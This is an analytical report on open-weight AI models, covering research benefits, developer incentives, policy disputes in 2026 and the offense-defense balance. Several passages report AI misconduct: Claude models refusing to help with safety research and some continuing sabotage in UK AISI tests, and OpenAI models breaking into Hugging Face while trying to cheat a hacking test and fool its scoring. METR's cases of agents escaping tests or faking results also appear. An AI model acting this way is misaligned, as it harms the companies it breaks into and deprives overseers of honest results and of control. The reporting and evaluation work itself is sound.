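People who study open models often improve them too. In Miller and colleagues' sample, 27% of the papers compressed models to make them cheaper to run, the same share that studied how models work internally. In 2022 a university team modified GPT-2 to test a way of handling long texts with less memory. Other researchers have cited the team's paper more than 2,000 times and widely adopted its method, which helps anyone who trains a large model, whatever its purpose. Safety research can also improve models, since a method that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more useful.

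Whether open models help overall therefore depends on how much they speed up each kind of research. Suppose the necessary safety work would take S years at today's pace, and AI dangerous enough to need it is C years away. If open models make safety research s times as fast and capability research c times as fast, the safety work is ready in time only if

S/s < C/c, which means s/c > S/C

With ten years of safety work to do and eight years to do it in, s must be more than 1.25 times c.

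| Effect of open models (illustration) | Safety work ready after | Dangerous AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 8 years |
| Safety research 50% faster, capability research 10% faster | 6.7 years | 7.3 years |
| Safety research 50% faster, capability research 30% faster | 6.7 years | 6.2 years |

In the last two rows, open models speed up safety research by the same amount, but in one of them the work is late. The people who defended open models in 2023 believed the models helped safety research more than capabilities research, because capability researchers need other people's weights less. Greenblatt also thinks that safety research benefits somewhat more. The essay suggests, more speculatively, that open models might even slow progress by reducing the largest companies' revenue and therefore investment in them.

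Neither speed-up has been measured, and the ratio may have fallen since 2023. The best open models were well behind then, so improvements to them mostly repeated what the leading companies already knew. Now that Moonshot and Z.ai are only months behind, published improvements are more likely to be new.

### Could vetted access do the same job?

Companies could let selected researchers study closed models without releasing the weights to everyone. In his essay, Greenblatt accepts that open models would offer much less benefit if companies gave safety researchers better access.

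The UK institute's work on Anthropic's models is a good example of what researchers can learn through vetted access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four closed models, one of them before release, as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research.

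In a later round, UK AISI found almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7. It also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. These figures concern particular closed models, so no study of open weights could have produced them. Testing before release also gives the developer a chance to fix a problem before customers encounter it.

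But vetted access can be too limited. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined a recent Claude model and concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* includes a guess that Apollo had no access to the model's internals.

Public fine-tuning services also lag behind. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the largest leading model OpenAI let the public fine-tune was GPT-4.1, then 14 months old. Researchers could instead fine-tune a newer open model that was much closer to the state of the art, if they could afford to run it.

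Better access is technically possible. A company could let outsiders read activations and apply steering vectors on its own computers, and could keep old versions available for people who want to repeat an experiment. Miller and colleagues explain that wider access could expose trade secrets, which gives companies a reason to refuse. A company that chooses its own examiners can also exclude a critic or end a programme that produces embarrassing results. Requiring companies to admit independent researchers would reduce that problem, but would probably give access to only hundreds of people, while thousands of students can download an open model without asking anyone.

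Vetted access can therefore replace open weights for testing particular closed models, and often works better. It is a much weaker replacement for the broad, cheap experimentation that the 2023 case relied on. Small open models can support much of that experimentation, so combining them with vetted access would weaken the research argument for publishing the most capable models.

### Has the research made AI safer?

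Open models have reduced the risk of loss of control only if a method developed on one also works on the strongest closed models, the companies that build those models use it, and it prevents harm that would otherwise have happened.

The first step is uncertain. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what interpretability methods reveal about deliberately altered models depends strongly on how researchers trained those models. A method that finds a planted fault may miss one that arose during ordinary training. The disagreement over steering vectors in GLM-5 and Claude also shows that results can differ between two large models or between two teams' experiments.

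Some evidence supports the second step. A forum post, *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, examines a report on the audit of a closed frontier model. The auditors used a technique that turns activations into readable text, and they detected the model covering up its behaviour. The post traces the technique to a paper published in December 2025, only months earlier. So research can move quickly from publication to the audit of a leading model. But a company with its own weights might have developed the same technique anyway, and this example doesn't show how much open models sped up its development.

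The third step has the least support. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed interpretability research to ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They say it is unclear whether current methods are suited to the most serious faults that ordinary testing misses. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, and that attackers can exploit the same knowledge.

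Open weights have clearly made particular results possible, including the partial repair of Llama-3.3-70B and the independent test of steering on GLM-5. They have probably also made safety research faster and more varied. None of these studies shows that open models have lowered the overall risk from AI. Showing that would require comparing the harm the research prevents with the extra misuse the releases allow.

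## How do the incentives of large companies and open communities differ?

A developer decides whether to release a model, but it receives only part of the benefit to society and bears only part of the harm. For example, a hospital that runs a free model usually pays the developer nothing, and the developer rarely compensates people who are scammed with the model's help.

A developer that cared only about itself would publish a model if

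G > p × min(H, W)

where G is what it expects to gain, p is the chance of a disaster, H is the harm the disaster would do, and W is everything the developer has to lose. The term min(H, W) means whichever of the two is smaller, because nobody can pay out more than they have.

Suppose a release has a 99% chance of earning its developer $10 million and a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and courts make the developer pay until its money runs out. Counting both the gain and the harm, the release loses about $10 million on average. But a developer with $100 million to lose can expect to gain about $9 million, so it publishes. Only a developer with more than $990 million to lose would choose not to publish.

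A developer whose losses are capped also benefits from a wider spread of outcomes. If the possible gain were $20 million and the possible harm $3 billion, the average result would hardly change, but the developer with $100 million could now expect to gain about $19 million. A selfish developer with little to lose therefore prefers the high-variance release.

On this reasoning, rich companies should be more careful than small groups, though no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Developers can also be too cautious, because they don't count the benefits that go to other people.

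### Four kinds of developer

| | Companies selling closed models | Companies publishing weights | Non-profit research groups | People who modify and share models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Meta, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek | EleutherAI, Ai2 | Hobbyists on Hugging Face |
| What they gain from release | Fees for access | Demand for their other products, attention, some licence fees | Research, reputation, independence | A model that suits them, recognition, sometimes income |
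| Who bears most of the harm | Outsiders | Outsiders | Outsiders | Outsiders |
| What lawsuits or lost reputation could cost them | Billions of dollars and many customers | Billions for the largest, but harm is harder to trace to them | Grants, staff and donated computing power | Usually little, especially under a pseudonym |
| Whether they can see misuse | Often, through their own service | Only on their own service | Rarely | Almost never |
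| Who can stop a release | Executives, the board, governments | Executives, the board, governments | The group's leaders, or whoever supplies the computers | Nobody else beforehand, though a website can delete the files |

Some companies fit more than one category. OpenAI sells access to closed models but has also published the open-weight gpt-oss models, and Moonshot sells access to models whose weights anyone can download.

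A company that runs a closed service keeps records, which help it spot misuse but also help people sue it. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and his ChatGPT conversations were central to their case. Someone harmed through a private copy of an open model would first have to prove which model was involved, then persuade a court to blame the developer as well as the person who misused it.

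Regulators can also make misconduct expensive for a large company. The European Commission can fine an AI developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). That would be about $6 billion for Meta, which took in about $200 billion in 2025, whereas someone who uploads an altered model under a false name risks almost nothing.

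Governments have left most release decisions to developers. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer makes these decisions on its own judgement, without a shared standard.

### Why companies give models away

The usual commercial reason for giving away a model is that the company sells something else people need when they use it, which economists call a complement. Suppose an office task needs a model and some computing time, each costing $1, and customers run 100 million tasks a year. A company that makes 40 cents of profit on each task's computing time earns $40 million. If somebody gives away an equally good model and customers then run 250 million tasks, that company's profit rises to $100 million, while a company that sells only the model loses all its income.

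Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, is in the position of the computing company. Alibaba is too, to some extent. Webster (2026) suggests in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people who use Alibaba's open Qwen models might buy more from China's cloud companies.

Meta's case is less direct, because it earns nearly all its money from advertising in its apps. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that the Llama models gave Meta influence over how other developers built AI, even as its rivals earned more by selling access to their own models. The free weights also put those rivals under financial pressure, according to Time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought the company was giving up little, because AI would stay so competitive that opening one model would not give anyone a massive advantage (Tech Edition, 2025).

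Young companies have other reasons to publish. Webster thinks the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 showed Chinese startups that an open release could help them attract investors and staff. A shortage of advanced chips also makes it hard for these startups to serve many customers while training their next model. An open release lets customers run the current model without using the developer's chips.

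Bostrom described some of these motives years earlier in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He points out that the inventor of an idea can profit from a head start, because rivals need time to copy even what is public. Moonshot gave itself a short head start with Kimi K3.1 Pro by selling it through its own service for twelve days before publishing the weights. Bostrom also says that openness helps a company hire the best young researchers, who want to publish their work and build a reputation.

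Companies sometimes release a model free to small users but require large businesses to negotiate terms, which may include payment. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 under a licence that requires a separate agreement with any company that uses the model in its products and has total revenue of more than $20 million a month. Lambert (2026) explains in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that other open-weight developers use similar terms to claim a share of what hosting companies earn from their models.

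These motives for releasing a model openly are strongest for a company whose model is not the best. A leading model can earn a lot through sales, but a trailing one may be worth more given away, as publicity or to push down a rival's prices. Companies therefore tend to keep the strongest models closed until a competitor with different priorities catches up.

### What moves volunteers

The people who founded EleutherAI had little prospect of profit. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a group of mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Its members wanted the public to be able to use and study a model like GPT-3, so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside a company. Anyone could join the group's chat server, start a project and recruit helpers.

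Reputation was also an incentive. Bostrom notes that volunteers on open-source software can demonstrate their skill to employers. At EleutherAI, some people with little background in computer science were leading research projects within weeks. But working in public let better-funded laboratories take the group's ideas and publish them without credit. Phang and colleagues decided that working openly was still worthwhile, so recognition can't have been their only aim.

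Because volunteers were unpaid, they lost interest, finished work late or never finished it. The group also depended on companies such as CoreWeave and Google for computing power, so it was less independent than it looked. A supplier that disliked a planned model could have made it very hard to train.

EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023 and now has 15 staff, some part-time, and about a dozen regular volunteers. It still objects to leaving decisions about AI to the employees of a few companies. Some of its research aims to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A company that keeps its weights private has less reason to pay for that work, although everyone who worries about open models would benefit from it. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its OLMo models with their training data and code.

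People who modify other developers' models are harder to describe as a group. Many only compress a model to run it on their own computer, or fine-tune it for a language or hobby. Others dislike it when a model refuses their requests. Eric Hartford, who made some of the first popular uncensored models, argued in 2023 that his computer should do what he wants, and that a novelist may need a model to write about evil characters. Someone with that view may not want to harm anyone, but criminals can download the same model.

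### Does openness leave less room for safety work?

A developer's incentives also depend on its competitors. Bostrom's main worry was that openness would narrow the gap between the leading developers just before somebody built AI much more capable than people. If they all have the same algorithms and code, they can differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front and the leader will have a smaller lead.

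A developer with a small lead might be unable to pause for safety work. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six more months of safety work after everything else is finished. A developer ten months ahead could do that work and still be first, but one three months ahead would fall behind a less careful rival. The more rivals there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

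The leader might also have to give up safety measures that make its AI less effective. If safeguards make a system k times slower, and progress doubles the speed of AI every D months, then using them sets a developer back by

D × log₂(k) months

If, for illustration, the speed of AI systems doubled every four months, safeguards that halved a system's speed would delay its developer by four months. In Bostrom's example, a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which would mean a delay of about 27 months. A developer with a three-month lead would lose its lead in either case.

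So far, safeguards have usually reduced performance much less. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is Meta's earlier Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and that the training lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only one point. But that training was meant to prevent misuse of a current model, while Bostrom was concerned with controlling a far more capable one.

Bostrom was also writing mainly about the open sharing of ideas and code. Published weights let a rival use a finished model but don't reveal everything about how to build the next one. Releasing them tightens the race most when developers publish their methods too, or when a rival can improve a published model more cheaply than it could train its own.

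How much a leading company can afford to slow down depends on its lead over its nearest rival. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) describes leads in AI as measured in weeks, while Raschka put the best open models about three months behind the best closed ones. If a closed company has another closed company a few weeks behind it, banning open models would give it hardly any extra time. Open models would matter much more if the closed companies agreed to slow down together. If they all stopped for six months, and open developers three months behind kept their pace, the open models would pass them halfway through.

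Bostrom also expected openness to help safety research less than other AI research, because safety researchers would share most of their work anyway. In 2023, by contrast, supporters of open models thought safety researchers gained the most from them. Bostrom's argument is weaker when applied to weights, because researchers who publish all their ideas still can't look inside a closed model.

Bostrom did not conclude that openness is bad overall. Openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it might bring those benefits sooner. Speed matters a great deal to someone who mainly cares about people alive today, because almost 1% of the world's people die each year, but someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care more about avoiding a catastrophe. On either view, he favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals.

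### Which developers test before they publish?

If developers with more to lose are more careful, they should also publish better safety tests. A comparison from August 2025 fits this prediction. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more testing and published the results of its worst-case tests. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability, but Petropoulos and colleagues found that neither company presented comparable tests. Both may have run some privately, but outsiders could not check.

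OpenAI's closed business gave it a reputation to protect, but it also had more experience with this kind of testing and faced more questions from Western governments. With so few companies to compare, these explanations are hard to separate. Chinese developers took more precautions in 2026, when Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for testing and Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training data. By then their models were more capable, and the companies had more to lose.

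Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of the particular risks of publishing weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Meta published a summary of the results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report later. If that report reveals a serious problem, Meta won't be able to withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

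EleutherAI relied on arguments more than tests. In 2021 its founders judged the danger of a release mainly by the model's size, and they explained their reasoning in public, which is more than many companies did at the time. Phang and colleagues admit that although the group thought carefully about releasing models, it could not check every public conversation for potentially harmful information and relied on its members' good sense.

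Two of EleutherAI's three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, later helped start Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture kept research private by default and decided case by case whether to publish a model. The two defended EleutherAI's earlier releases and said the new rule would make them think harder about each publication. Secrecy also suits a company that hopes to sell its work, so their change of practice may reflect Conjecture's commercial interests as well as their own caution.

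Individuals have the least reason to test the models they release. Petropoulos and colleagues write that after gpt-oss was released, hundreds of versions appeared that had been altered to remove its refusals. The people who made them did not have to repeat OpenAI's tests, and many could not have afforded to.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta is the most useful case because it has moved in both directions. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that a good future for AI needed open source, partly to stop a few companies from holding all the power (Fortune, 2025). He was more guarded in July 2025, when Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that the company must be careful about what it makes open source.

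Meta was also looking for income. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) describes how the company hired a new research team and prioritized models that it could keep private and charge for. It released the first, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Meta's shares jumped 6%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though we can't tell from a one-day rise whether investors liked the model or the decision to keep it closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include open models.

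He returned to the subject in August with a 6,500-word essay arguing that the greatest danger was too much control by one government or company. The same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2. PPC Land counted 16 mentions of open source in the essay and none of advertising. Nolan suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

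In September, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October, it launched a stronger closed model and, three days later, published Muse Spark Open. Meta describes the closed model as one of its two most capable (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Lambert ranked the closed model close to the best from OpenAI and Google, and Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models that people could already download.

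Meta published the model that had stronger free competitors and kept the one it could sell, as one would expect from a company acting in its commercial interest. But Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave both security and performance as reasons for usually keeping the most advanced technology closed. A company worried about misuse would also publish the weaker model first. To tell the two motives apart, one would need to see what Meta does with a model that is valuable but harmless, or one that is dangerous but no longer worth selling.

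European law probably explains little of this. The EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some paperwork, and Kitson thinks Meta's strategy fits that exemption. The exemption fits Muse Glimmer, which has a standard open-source licence, but it fits Muse Spark Open much less well, because its licence restricts commercial use and the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, however open they are.

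The essay also promised a new check on Meta's decisions. Axios reports that an independent board will have the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. If the board uses that power, Meta's executives will no longer be the only people in the company who judge whether a release is safe enough.

### Are companies and communities the right contrast?

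Volunteers no longer train the strongest open models, and communities now mostly modify what companies publish. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest open-source language model in the world in early 2022, but Kimi K3 has 140 times as many weights. Lambert estimated that without the October 2026 releases from Meta and the American startup Reflection, more than 20 open-weight models from Chinese companies would have been better than the best Western one.

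This objection is largely correct. A company's interests determine whether a powerful model becomes public, but after that, thousands of other people with their own motives determine what it becomes. A company with billions of dollars at stake may publish a well-tested model, and a hobbyist with nothing at stake may remove its refusals the same week. The company benefits when outsiders improve its model but is rarely held responsible when they make it more dangerous.

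The large role of companies also gives governments more influence over open models than they would have over a movement of volunteers. Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights and concludes that officials did not regard Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk. Perhaps a dozen companies make the strongest open models, and all of them have offices, staff and bank accounts that a government can reach. Persuading these companies to accept common safety tests would be difficult, but much easier than persuading everyone who uploads a modified model.

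### Commercial interests in the 2026 dispute

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* that Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban and described less capable open models as "a public good".

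Nvidia gains when more people run models, whoever made them. Anthropic competes with cheap open models and was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they face the same competition. Both also publish some open-weight models, Google rents out computing power, and signing a letter requires little of a company. The following month, OpenAI's president warned about the hacking capabilities of open models.

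Both sides wanted other help from the government. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied officials over large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of copying Claude this way. Zuckerberg, whose company was about to publish Muse Spark Open, asked the government to remove obstacles for American open models. He warned that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead.

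These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. For example, Amodei said that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals, even though a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

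## Could keeping models closed produce the wider spread?

Many supporters of open models think that keeping models closed produces the wider range of outcomes, while people who oppose open release usually treat closed models as the cautious choice, with a narrower range. The supporters argue that if a few companies hold the strongest AI, a mistake at one company, a theft from it, or an abuse of power by the people who run it can affect everyone.

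### Error, theft and the seizure of power

If everyone relies on one model, a single failure can affect them all at once. Suppose each AI provider has a 10% chance of a serious failure in any year. If everyone uses the same provider, an average of 10% of users are affected per year, but in any given year it is either all of them or none, so the standard deviation is 30 percentage points. If users divide evenly among ten providers that fail independently, the average is still 10%, but the standard deviation drops to about 9.5 points.

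In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A newsletter article, *Fable's Return and Fallout*, traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable 5 to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

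Whether or not the government was right, Anthropic's customers had no say. People running a downloaded model could have carried on using it, for the same reason that nobody can recall a dangerous one. The British government has since begun to assess what losing access to American models would cost the country, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

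Someone who steals the best closed model gains an ability that most potential victims lack, and if nobody notices the theft, the victims won't know to prepare. Stealing an open-weight model gives no such advantage, because everyone else can have it too. The thief's advantage lasts only until other developers catch up, so it matters more when the stolen model is far ahead.

The most extreme danger is that a company or government with much stronger AI than anyone else could use it to take power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and AI that did their work would remove that check. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful models and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He has also said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies have gained "almost overnight,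 almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are deciding who may work on the most advanced models and which research is permissible. One of Konwinski's examples is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a customer seemed to be using it to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks its real mistake was to assume it had the right to make the decision. A 2024 essay from the British think tank Chatham House had already described centralised control as a systemic risk that openness could reduce. It criticised a well-known list of AI risks by DeepMind researchers for mentioning this risk only indirectly.

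But a company that controls its model can also refuse a government's demands. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not supply a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost business with the Defense Department and its partners as a result. A developer could not have withheld an open-weight model from the Pentagon, since anyone can download the weights and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. Open weights make it harder for one group to monopolise AI, but they also give every government the same tools for surveillance.

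Concentration could widen the range of outcomes even if the group in control would probably use its power well. Suppose that group has an 80% chance of achieving a very good result, scored at 90 out of 100, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, scored at 0. If power is dispersed, rivals hold each other back, so a good result scores only 70.

| World (illustration) | Score if things go well | Chance of disaster | Average | Standard deviation |
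|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group in control | 90 | 20% | 72 | 36 |
| Dispersed power, little misuse | 70 | 5% | 66.5 | 15 |
| Dispersed power, much misuse | 70 | 20% | 56 | 28 |

The concentrated world has the widest spread in the table, as supporters of open models would expect. But a world of dispersed power with a lot of misuse is worse, because it has the same chance of disaster and a lower average. The important numbers are the chances of disaster, which nobody has measured for either kind of world.

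### The letter of July 24

This argument reached Washington in July 2026, when officials were considering action against Chinese open models after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the options included sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. Twenty-five companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), an open letter against restricting open models, on July 24. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by August 2 and credited Microsoft with organising the letter, although news reports usually linked it to NVIDIA's Jensen Huang.

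The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights at release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still argued against prohibiting open models, saying that closed ones are not inherently safe either. Attackers can break into a closed model or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If society depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, and a few providers keep control of critical technology.

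Their other main argument was that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. If many teams have the weights, more people can look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The signatories compared this with open-source software, which runs much of the internet and, they said, had shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and shared evaluation tools.

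The argument about single points of failure is strong, and the June shutdown had just demonstrated it. The comparison with software is weaker, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct a faulty line, and a corrected model doesn't replace the copies people already have. Defenders may well need strong models, but that doesn't mean the models must be open. A closed developer could give security teams special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, though the developer would then decide who counts as a defender.

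### Amodei's reply

Anthropic, which had declined to sign the letter, published a reply on July 27 in which Amodei agreed with much of it. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He opposed a ban partly because he thought the most dangerous model might be one an authoritarian government trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

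Amodei disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

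He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release, so that decisions would rest on evidence about each model. He said the tests would have to be global, so China would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because China would benefit too.

The American government, by contrast, showed the main AI companies a testing framework on August 4 that covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Submitting a model is voluntary, and American open-weight models are exempt, at least at first. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also reported the exemption and said the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If open weights can't be withdrawn, it seems odd to exempt them from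 tests that could find a problem before release.

The letter and the reply agree on more than the public quarrel suggested. Neither proposes a ban, and both acknowledge that a developer loses control of published weights. They mainly disagree about whether a capability that everyone has is more useful for attack or for defence. Tests before release can answer part of that question by showing what a model lets an attacker do, but they can't show how quickly hospitals install updates or factories can make a vaccine.

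### Why software and biology differ

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with how easy it is to prevent that harm. The same model can favour defenders in one field and attackers in another, because the balance depends on what people have to do to protect themselves.

In software, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, but defenders have some advantages. A company can search its own source code before it ships a program, using the same model an attacker would use later. Once somebody has written a fix, copying it to another million computers takes almost no effort. Fixing a flaw removes it permanently, so if programmers fixed flaws faster than they created new ones, programs would become steadily safer.

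Attackers have advantages too, since they need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them. If a company has 100 serious flaws and a 99% chance of fixing each one in time, there is a 63% chance that at least one remains. Some hospital equipment and factory machinery rarely gets updates.

People's immune systems can't be updated remotely the way software can. The COVID-19 vaccines are about the fastest defence of this kind so far. Researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. The first vaccine to be widely used in the West was authorised that December, and producing and delivering billions of doses took much longer. Most of that time went on trials, manufacturing and distribution, so AI that designs vaccines faster would shorten the part that takes the least time.

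The difference determines how much good it does to keep a dangerous ability closed for a few months. Suppose defenders start work when a closed model first has some ability and finish after D months, while attackers get an equally capable open model after A months. People are then exposed for

max(0, D − A) months

which means D − A, or zero if the defenders finish first. The table uses open models that arrive after four months and after seven, the range that AISI found for the gap in hacking. The times for defence are made up.

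| Defence (illustration) | Time needed | Exposed if the open model arrives after 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software company fixing its own service | 1 month | 0 months | 0 months |
| A hospital waiting for its supplier | 6 months | 2 months | 0 months |
| Vaccines against a new virus | 36 months | 32 months | 29 months |

Three more months would protect the hospital completely but shorten the exposure to the virus by less than a tenth. If Amodei is right about biology, the current gap between open and closed models is too short, and somebody would have to keep the ability out of open models for years.

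The balance in biology may be less lopsided than this. Some defences, such as protective masks, cleaner indoor air, and checks by companies that make DNA to order, work against many viruses and can be ready in advance. An attacker also needs laboratory skill, which a language model may not be able to supply. Amodei attributes the danger to sufficiently capable models, not current ones. But the letter's signatories supported their general claim about defence with examples from cybersecurity, where defenders can patch software, and the claim is much less convincing for biology.

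### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face, shortly before the letter, tested several of these claims. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's network. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion, and its staff had closed the flaws the agents used to get in. At that point the company didn't know whose model the agents were using.

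The staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done. They first tried leading closed models through the developers' services, but the safeguards blocked their requests. The requests contained real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

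OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, were responsible for the intrusion. They had been trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI also confirmed that when its staff contacted Hugging Face, the company had already stopped the intrusion and was investigating it with open models. Both companies' accounts therefore support the basic story, though only Hugging Face could describe the refusals.

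According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not learn of its models' role until about a week after the break-in. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. An outside company therefore spotted the failure before the developer did, which partly contradicts the letter's claim that outsiders can't detect such failures. But outsiders could not identify the cause without OpenAI's records. When OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood examine transcripts from a single week, the groups corrected a common belief about the attack's purpose. They found that the models were mostly trying to learn how to fool the automatic scoring, because they already had a way to produce the answers.

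Xinhua reported that Anthropic had also admitted its models had intruded into other companies' systems. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The break-in shows that keeping weights private doesn't confine the effects of a mistake to the company. It is weaker evidence that closed models are worse than open ones in this respect, because developers of open-weight models also train and test in private before they publish and could have a similar accident. Being closed helped OpenAI limit the damage. The company shut down and encrypted the prototype and paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to Kahn.

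The case for open models as tools of defence is stronger, but Hugging Face qualified it, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. Joining earlier would have prevented the blocked requests, but to use those models Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen passwords to another company.

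Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has its own AI specialists and powerful computers, and it earns its money from open models. A reader of its report asked whether a smaller company could have done the same. Another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop machines are enough to run GLM-5.2 for this purpose, which many businesses could afford, though not every clinic or school could. Attackers can also buy these machines and run the same model.

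The repairs fit the view that software defenders can recover quickly, whereas a biological accident would not have been over in a few weeks. Hugging Face had closed the flaws by the time it announced the break-in. OpenAI's models had escaped through a flaw in another company's software, and Willison (2026) pointed out that by July 28 that company's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

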